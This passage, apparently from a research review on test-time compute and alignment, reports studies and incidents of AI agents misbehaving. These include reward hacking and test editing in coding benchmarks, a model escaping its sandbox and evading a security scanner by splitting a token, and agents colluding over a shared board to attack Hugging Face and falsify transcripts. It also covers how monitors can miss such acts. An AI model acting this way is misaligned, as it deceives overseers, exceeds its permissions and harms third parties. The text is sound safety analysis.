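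Newer results show that the benefit is not general. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) tested models on disturbed inputs. As reasoning deepened, accuracy on clean inputs improved, but the paper's measure of degradation rose steadily in two Qwen3 models and GLM-4.6 on a logic test, and in Claude Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics. The paper calls this "alignment collapse", though on such tasks it is closer to a loss of robustness than to a change in goals. The earlier study found the opposite effect for attacks on o1.

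*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested a related hope, that long reasoning reduces cognitive biases because it works like careful human deliberation. The researchers varied the reasoning budget and measured how many tokens the models used. The results count against the comparison with human deliberation and are consistent with earlier work, in which a hint in the prompt produced a model's answer but the chain of thought justified that answer without mentioning the hint.

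A difference in training may explain both groups of results. Deliberative alignment taught the models which rules to consult, so more reasoning gave them more chances to apply those rules. A model without that training can use the same tokens to elaborate on a distractor or defend its first answer. If this explanation is right, training objectives for the content of reasoning matter more as budgets grow. None of these experiments tests it directly by comparing two models that differ only in that training across a range of budgets.

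### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

A safety failure that recurs in every run calls for a different remedy from one that appears in only some runs. In an essay, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a highly intelligent AI would consistently pursue one goal. He pointed out that humans are often "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour, and suggested that an AI might be too. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, developed a way to measure this inconsistency.

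They run a model many times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes average out to zero.

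Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to order 100 boxes, and error is the average squared difference from 100.

| Agent's orders | Average order | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 102 or 118, equally often | 110 | 100 | 64 | 164 | 0.39 |
| 97 or 105, equally often | 101 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 0.94 |

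The first agent behaves as if it had a different target, while the second is unreliable. The last agent has by far the smallest error but a high error-incoherence, because error-incoherence depends on the make-up of the error, not its size.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split based on KL divergence. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and the safety questions from the previous experiments, usually with at least 30 runs per question. When they grouped questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting, and for software repairs it rose with the number of actions.

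Because models also tend to reason longer on harder questions, the researchers then compared runs on the same question. For each science question and software repair, they split the runs at the median length. The longer half had similar accuracy but considerably higher error-incoherence. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the cause, but other explanations remain possible. For example, a question might have one answer that a short argument can support and several that need a long one. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the question's structure, regardless of how extra reasoning affects the model.

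However, increasing the reasoning budget itself on science questions improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's main finding, that failures become less consistent as models reason and act for longer, therefore describes a difference between longer and shorter runs. It doesn't show that giving a model a larger reasoning budget makes it less consistent.

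Parallel compute can also reduce inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. If the shop averaged four orders from the agent that orders 90 or 110, the variance would fall from 100 to 25. Averaging four orders from the agent that always orders 110 would still give 110. Training still has to fix consistent errors, because averaging doesn't reduce them.

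Best-of-N, by contrast, benefits from varied answers when the score used to choose among them is good. Training a model to be consistent can therefore conflict with training it to produce a wider range of answers for later selection.

### What inconsistent failures would mean for training

If advanced systems mostly fail inconsistently, an agent that occasionally causes an accident would be a more likely danger than one that pursues the wrong goal across thousands of runs. Developers should then give more weight to training that makes runs reliable, for example by rewarding agents for noticing and correcting their own errors. Hägele and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and add that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important, because a flawed training objective is a source of bias. As models improve, variance and failures to learn the objective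 may shrink, leaving the flawed objective as the main source of error.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, disputes several steps in this argument. One objection is that high error-incoherence doesn't show that a model is incapable of pursuing a goal, because the measure is a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence close to 1, but its errors are so small that it would be highly effective at whatever it was doing. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

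RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from an unwanted tendency. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. But the small networks' bias came from failing to follow the procedure, and none had learned a rival goal. The way such errors shrink is weak evidence about a capable system that pursues something its developers did not intend.

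The evidence on model size is also mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was very noisy and either flat or slightly toward inconsistency. Error consistency has a much stronger relation with reasoning length, and RobertM does not dispute that relation.

Another limitation is that the study cannot show how often longer runs produce reward hacking, the failure that selection by a flawed score favours. In the software test, Hägele and colleagues counted a run as perfect if its code passed every unit test. A program that passed by recognising the tests would therefore be scored as having no error, and would add to neither bias nor variance.

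### More search steps with the same model

SpecBench's hidden tests can reveal that failure, and Zhao and colleagues also used them to track the gap between visible and hidden scores as a search continued. The models stayed fixed and only the number of steps grew, so this is one of the better tests of the effect of more compute alone. In the typical run, the gap stayed above zero throughout, and for AIDE and a simple chain of revisions it grew late in the search. The worst tenth of runs had much larger gaps, which often widened.

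The result differed between search methods, and the curve was flatter in the typical run for a method that revised repeatedly but kept the best version so far. Adding more visible tests did not always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

Carlini's compiler, which a team of agents wrote outside SpecBench, shows how a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without any exploit. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The agents had developed it against a large test suite that contained only valid programs, so months more work against that suite would not have revealed the fault.

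In an earlier version of the SpecBench study, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model with that kernel. Between step 10 and step 100 of the search, the share of tasks on which only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% to 57.8%.

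Some of that rise comes from how the study defined hacking. A run can count as hacking only after its visible score has improved, and more runs have improved by step 100 than by step 10. Even a tiny visible gain counted, so a kernel that ran 1% faster in isolation and made no difference to training was a "hack". *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) counts a kernel as a hack only if it is more than 2% faster in isolation and either loses over half of that gain in a real training run or crashes there. The earlier study's figures are good evidence that the gap between visible and real progress grows as search goes on, but weaker evidence that models deliberately cheat more.

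The agents could also spend some of their computation reviewing their own work for exploits. Reviews after every improvement lowered the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviews after a random 15% of steps lowered it to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help. On a second benchmark of ten algorithm-design problems, the hacking rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with reviews after every improvement. These uneven results suggest a lot of chance variation, and they give developers little reason to rely on self-review while the search still rewards the visible score.

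### Flaws that searches found in automatic scorers

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels. Outside users soon found that some of the reported speedups were false. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

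Mathematical scorers can have similar gaps. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve to dozens of problems. They warn that it sometimes exploited a weak verifier instead of solving the problem. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the verifier checks only a finite set of points, the search can find functions that dip below zero between those points.

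An exploit can be tailored to the exact size of a test's input, as a case from July 2026 shows. The task in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) was to speed up ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and did the calculation properly for any other dimensions. The scorer recorded a 374-fold speedup, the largest on the benchmark.

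That second branch makes an innocent mistake unlikely, since the kernel was correct wherever the shortcut did not apply. Hidden tests with negative inputs exposed the shortcut immediately. In all three cases, the scorer's checks were exact but incomplete. More search makes finding such a gap more likely, but adding the missing check removes the reward for exploiting it in every later attempt.

### More attempts at an impossible task

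Cheating is easiest to count when a task cannot be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the unit tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. Agents were prompted to follow the instructions, so any run that passed the tests had cheated. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised them or redefined what "equal" means.

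On software repair tasks with contradictory tests, allowing agents up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised success on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. After each submission, the agents learned which tests had failed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of extra attempts.

The increase is much smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If each submission had a separate 33% chance of cheating, a run of ten would include cheating 98% of the time. The actual rate of 38% suggests that a model tends either to cheat on a given task or not to, and that further attempts rarely lead it to cheat if it didn't at first.

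Instructions had a much larger effect. On short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the prompt that encouraged it most and 1% under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. On software repairs, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by using a set phrase to ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent that has to continue until its budget runs out cannot end an impossible task honestly in this way.

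### Difficulty, instructions and memory

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ways to cheat that a program can detect with certainty. The agents play text games with access to a simulated file system. In some games, the file system contains a hidden file with the solution, or source code with a bug that lets a player break the rules. The program records a hack when an agent reads the file or uses the bug, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

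The main experiments used three American models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus). Each played the word-guessing game Wordle and two puzzles at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level. In most combinations of model and game, hacking became more common as the game got harder.

This experiment did not vary compute as such. In Wordle, Roth and colleagues made the game harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the agents cheated more. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more when they had more attempts. The two results are compatible if the effect of a larger budget depends on whether honest work can succeed. Extra guesses help an honest Wordle player, but extra submissions can't help an honest programmer pass contradictory tests.

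Instructions reduced hacking here too, but did not eliminate it. All five models hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less still when explicitly forbidden to hack. Pressure had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even hacked somewhat less when threatened with replacement than when simply told to win.

In the experiment closest to a long agent run, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row with persistent memory of all the earlier ones. Qwen and Kimi never hacked in this setting, so the results come from 20 sequences for each of the other three models. Hacking often began only after several games, and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, a pattern Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

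That pattern alone doesn't prove that the first hack caused the later ones. If agents hacked every game in half the sequences and none in the other half, the rate after a first hack would be 100% and the overall rate 50%, even if memory had no effect. In many sequences the first hack came late, which makes such a fixed split less likely. An agent that has found the solution file may also hack again simply because it knows where the file is. Researchers could separate these causes by giving some agents a memory of an earlier hack and others only the file's location.

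The classification is also strict, because reading the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent opened it out of curiosity. In the broader benchmark, the instructions did not forbid looking at other files. Hacking rates in that benchmark varied widely between opportunities to cheat. GPT-5.4, one of 12 models tested, never read a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of sequences. Training that removes one kind of cheating may therefore leave another in place.

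The weights did not change during the ten games, so the late hacks came from a tendency already in the model and the context that built up as it played. A developer who trained and tested these agents only on single games would have seen many of them play honestly and could not have corrected what they did in the seventh game.

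## Reports on long-running agents inside AI companies and test institutes

During 2026, agents that ran for hours or days at AI companies and at a government test institute failed in ways that nobody had designed an experiment to find. Developers and outside investigators reconstructed these failures from the agents' records. The runs were longer and the models stronger than in the games and coding tests described so far, but many conditions differed at once, so the causes are harder to establish.

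### A model trained to keep working

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that was built for very long tasks and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran.

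One case came from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used to measure expenditure horizons. The model found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then submitted its result to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that step. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

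In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it changed its method to avoid the scanner and wrote that it was doing so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI stresses that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows the whole run, and gave users more control. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI acknowledges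 that replays do not always reproduce the original behaviour. It had also seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use, which is better evidence that the safeguards work.

### Training a model to remember its instructions

One of these repairs directly concerns the choice of training objective. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to remember them, and the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (runs).

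Each time a long-running agent summarises its older text, it can drop an instruction, and this forgetting can build up in a way that short tests hardly detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model keeps a given instruction through 99% of its summaries and another through 99.9%. The two are almost indistinguishable after one summary. After 50, the first model still has the instruction 61% of the time and the second 95%. After 200, the figures are 13% and 82%. Training a model to retain instructions can therefore matter much more at large budgets than at small ones. OpenAI does not say whether summaries caused the forgetting in its models.

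More running time exposed this weakness, and a change in training reduced it. That supports the weaker claim about test-time compute, that training still matters but different objectives become important. The support is thin, though, because OpenAI reports the result in one sentence, without figures, and made several other repairs at about the same time. A proper test would compare two versions of the model that differ only in this training, at several run lengths.

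Better memory also can't fix every failure in the report. The model that worked around the scanner knew what the scanner was for. In the speedrun, the model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack, and training for memory would help with that. Or it may have remembered the instruction but given the contest's rules priority, in which case it would need to learn whose instructions count.

### Cheating on the longest tasks

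For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, the agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the risk report, also highlights this figure. The true share may be higher, because METR's human reviewers usually check only suspicious runs and could miss cheating that looks like ordinary success.

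The percentage is a share of successful runs, not of all runs. If 100 attempts produced 25 apparent successes and four of those were cheats, the percentage would be 16%, although only 4% of all attempts had succeeded by cheating. The share among successes often matters more for alignment, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour runs that score well. In this example, a developer who rewarded every apparent success would be rewarding a cheat about one time in six.

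A capability measurement can also depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and obtained a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure. According to a July 2026 report by eWeek, a technology news site, counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

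The risk report also collects 44 incidents in which agents knowingly went beyond their task, deceived someone, or both. They come from companies' published documents, private reports to METR and METR's own tests. A company that looks harder for incidents will contribute more of them, so the collection can't show how common they are or which company's models are safest. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent took an egregious action to gain long-term power.

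### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a piece of software and a known vulnerability. The agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Some stuck agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced more than 70,000 messages and files to about 1,200 agents over less than a week. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data and code.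 About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, among other things, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its accounts, OpenAI does not say that this research model is the one in its earlier report.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would examine their records and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scoring worked.

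OpenAI's version of the test never made this check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. The agents were therefore pursuing a score that existed only in their reasoning, and it matched neither OpenAI's actual scoring nor the instructions, which told them to use only the specified vulnerability. A better verifier would not have changed their behaviour, because they never saw the real one. However, training can strengthen or weaken their habit of reasoning about graders.

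OpenAI's summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online, which it names as a primary driver. The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. But Wijk and colleagues point out that many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, which makes a search for one a less likely reason for the attack.

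Not every agent pursued only its own score. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others. Some refused to take part, including one that read about the attack on the message board and reasoned that it was "clearly unethical". These agents had the same instructions as the others and, in most cases, presumably the same weights, so the model's training did not determine the outcome of every run.

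### What the investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the non-profit Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, where they had access to the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

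Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did much of the analysis, although it was one of the two models in the incident. One of its agents overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception by the analysis agents but could not rule it out.

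The transcripts are also incomplete, covering a little over 90% of the participating agents' activity on the board by the investigators' estimate. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the automated scorer. More extensive falsification might have gone unnoticed.

The transcripts are also limited as evidence about causes. Nearly all of them came from agents that had used the message board, so they don't show how participants differed from other agents. "Tens of thousands" of agents were launched, which means at least 20,000, so the 1,200 participants were at most about 6% of the total. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Either rate could be different in another test.

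### Tasks that could not be done

The strongest statistic about the cause is that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898), according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

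An agent can't honestly pass an impossible task, and ExploitGym gave these agents little reason to stop. This fits the results of ImpossibleBench, where giving two OpenAI models a way to ask for human help greatly reduced their cheating. But the "unsolved" tasks include very hard ones as well as impossible ones. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't solve, so the statistic doesn't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a longer run.

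ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit as specified, according to Wijk and colleagues. If the same share of tasks is impossible, that is roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have passed some impossible tasks by unintended means, in which case a pass on one of those tasks is a sign of cheating.

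Bad tasks explain why agents looked for workarounds, but not why so many were willing to attack an unrelated company when they could have stopped and reported the problem.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records and found that similar behaviour had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own outputs with those of a hidden original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

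In a training run that contributed to the research model, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, became much more common. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of legitimate training that taught models to divide work among several agents through an approved tool. That could also explain why some agents sacrificed their own tasks for the group.

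The timing supports the view that the behavior began in training. Agents left messages for one another during training runs in May, two months before the attack. In the first known case, the agent needed a file it could not obtain, so training contained broken tasks too. On such a task, only a successful exploit earns a reward, so every reward pushes the model toward exploits.

Training for pass@N, which rewards the best of N attempts, could make this problem worse. It gives the most weight to tasks the model almost never solves, and a broken task is always one of these until an exploit works. At N = 16, the first successful exploit would count nearly 16 times as much as in standard training, so a developer using this objective would have more reason to find and remove broken tasks first. This is an inference from the pass@N formula, and OpenAI does not say that it used such an objective.

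OpenAI's evidence about training is still correlational. The model became more capable during the same run, and a more capable model can find more exploits even if it is no more likely to look for them. OpenAI also used knowledge of the incident to improve its detection method, and has not reported a comparison with a model trained without the rewarded exploits. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

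In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The models kept what they had learned, but the setup seems to have largely determined whether they acted on it.

### Running time and shared work

The best evidence that compute itself has an effect comes from the agents' reasoning budgets. OpenAI gave agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and the share that joined the message board rose with reasoning effort. Since OpenAI set the budgets, this is closer to an experiment than a comparison of runs that happened to differ in length would be. However, part of the increase may come from exposure, because an agent that runs for three days has more time to come across a message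 board than one that runs for an hour, even if both would react to it in the same way.

The number of agents mattered because they stopped working independently. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a particular way into a system. On average one agent will find it, and no others can use it if the agents are isolated. There is a 63% chance that at least one finds it, in which case all 1,000 can use it if they share discoveries. Similarly, on 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working copy, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%.

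Sharing also weakened the limits on individual budgets. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Capping each run therefore did not limit the total computation used on one problem, and the theory of N independent attempts no longer described what the agents could do together.

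Agents influenced one another's judgement as well as their abilities. OpenAI describes an agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as authorisation and ran the code. To avoid this, it needed both to remember its original instructions and to recognise that another agent had no authority to change them.

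Controlled research on such groups has only begun. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to harm in a group.

### Two comparison cases

Anthropic's reproduction of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a long run with many agents can succeed. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 agents for 28.7 hours. One agent led and the rest helped, and they shared their work through a database that Anthropic provided. The software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to continue. The agents completed the proof with a third of the output tokens that an earlier, human-directed team had used.

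The conditions differed from OpenAI's in almost every way that might matter. Anthropic knew that the task was possible because the earlier team had done it. A proof checker tested the result, and the agents had an approved way to communicate. They had no internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. The success is therefore evidence against the idea that scale alone makes agents overstep their bounds, but it doesn't show which of the other conditions kept these agents within them.

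The other case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

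| | OpenAI, ExploitGym | AISI, hacking exercise | Anthropic, Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or agents | Tens of thousands | 122 | 1,000 |
| Could agents succeed as intended? | Often not | Yes, but some prompts suggested otherwise | Yes |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open | Blocked |
| Approved channel between agents | No | No | Yes |
| Reported result | About 700 agents joined an attack | Unauthorised actions in 10 runs | Completed proof |

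AISI's case helps separate the explanations. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to succeed as intended, so misbehavior did not always require a faulty task. It also occurred without thousands of agents.

Differences between models suggest that training affects how often agents act without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some runs also had faulty prompts, so the models may not have faced equal conditions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

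The cases suggest that the proposed causes reinforced one another at OpenAI. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for workarounds, and training had made them more likely to use forbidden ones. Long runs gave them time to find one, and the message board let hundreds of agents copy it. How much each factor contributed is unknown. OpenAI could find out by running a sealed copy of the test with model versions from before and after the rewarded exploits, while varying the budget, the tasks and the agents' ability to communicate.

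### Rewarding an agent for stopping

OpenAI is already expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training environments are also meant to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to keep to their original task and permissions when they find exposed credentials or meet persuasive peers.

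A reward for stopping has to exceed what the agent would earn on average by cheating. Suppose success earns 1 point, and an agent is 90% sure that its task is impossible. If cheating goes undetected 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 points on average. Correctly reporting an impossible task must then earn more than a third of a point, because the agent will be right only 90% of the time. If cheating goes undetected 95% of the time, even a full point is not enough, and the developer has to improve detection first.

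Too large a reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible creates the opposite problem. Consider an agent that thinks its task is 50% likely to be impossible and expects honest work to succeed 30% of the time. If a correct report earns 0.8 points and a solution earns 1, stopping at once is worth 0.4 and continuing is worth 0.3, so the agent learns to give up on tasks it could often have solved. Grading these reports also requires knowing which tasks are impossible. For the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI's data show only that no model had solved them yet.

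## Studies of monitoring: what can be seen during a run, and at what cost

Rewarding agents for stopping works only if the developer catches most cheating. No team of people can read runs of millions of tokens, so automated monitors do most of the reading. A monitor can use a model's actions, its chain of thought or the numerical activity inside its network. Monitorability is how well the monitor can predict the model's behaviour from that material. Longer runs make this prediction easier in one way and harder in another.

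### More to read and more to miss

Suppose a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each mention of a forbidden plan in an agent's reasoning. The monitor catches the plan 30% of the time if the agent mentions it once, 83% if it mentions it five times, and 97% if it mentions it ten times.

Harmless runs get longer too. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a run of 100 actions has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, while a run of 10,000 actions produces ten on average. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 actions to bring the longer run's chance of a false alarm down to about 10%. Raising the alarm threshold does this, but also makes the monitor miss more real problems.

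Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from their combination. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July got past the security scanner by splitting an authentication token, which works like a password, into two disguised fragments and rejoining them while its program ran. A monitor that checked each command separately would have found only meaningless strings, whose purpose was clear from the full record.

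OpenAI then added a whole-run monitor, which can pause the session and let the user decide whether to continue. If this kind of monitor has to summarise a long record to fit it in, the summary can omit the one line needed to understand a later action.

### Measuring whether reasoning is readable

Ideally, a developer would check whether the written reasoning matches the computation inside the model, but nobody can yet read that computation well enough. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two substitutes that an AI judge can score from 0 to 4:

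- **Legibility:** whether a person can follow the reasoning. Gibberish scores 0, and so does reasoning in a different language from the prompt.
- **Coverage:** whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A score of 3 means that most of the steps are there, but not all.

The judge scores chains of thought only on hard problems that the model solved. On an easy problem, the model may not need the written reasoning, and a failed attempt may be hard to read because the model was confused. To test the judge, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains of thought, for example by encoding the text or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as they should.

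Five models from 2025 scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. There were occasional lapses. For instance, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave a final solution that did not appear in its reasoning.

We can learn little about rare cases from these averages. A coverage score of 99% could mean that every chain of thought omits a minor detail, or that one in a hundred omits everything. The scores also measure only models' default behavior on exam-style questions. Emmons and colleagues present them as an early warning for developers, to be used alongside tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

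OpenAI has studied monitorability more directly, by testing how well a monitor predicts behaviour. According to Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI's Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the study used 13 evaluations and found frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and more reasoning tokens generally improved monitorability. More test-time compute can therefore help a monitor if the model spends it on written reasoning, but a run can also grow by adding thousands of actions with hardly any reasoning attached to each.

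### What training for short reasoning removes

Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have a motive to train models to reason briefly. Such training favors keeping only the text that helps the model reach a correct answer, so it can remove text that only a monitor needs.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of monitorability after training GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a reward that favoured short reasoning when the answer was correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average chain of thought shrank from 71 sentences to 24. An AI judge scored the reasoning for legibility and coverage, and the combined score was the square root of their product, so reasoning with a perfect 4 for legibility but a 1 for coverage scores only 2. The researchers then trained the model again to try to restore its monitorability.

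| Question set | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss restored by second training | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The recovery was largest on GPQA-Diamond, which resembles the questions used for training, and much smaller in mathematics. The judge also scored four chains of thought per question and kept the lowest score. By that stricter measure, the second training recovered 60.8% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond.

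The new objective rewards reasoning that carries information about the answer. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each with its answer. The program then asks how much more likely an answer is after its own reasoning than after a typical one:

score = log P(answer, given its own reasoning) - log (average P(answer) over all the sampled reasoning)

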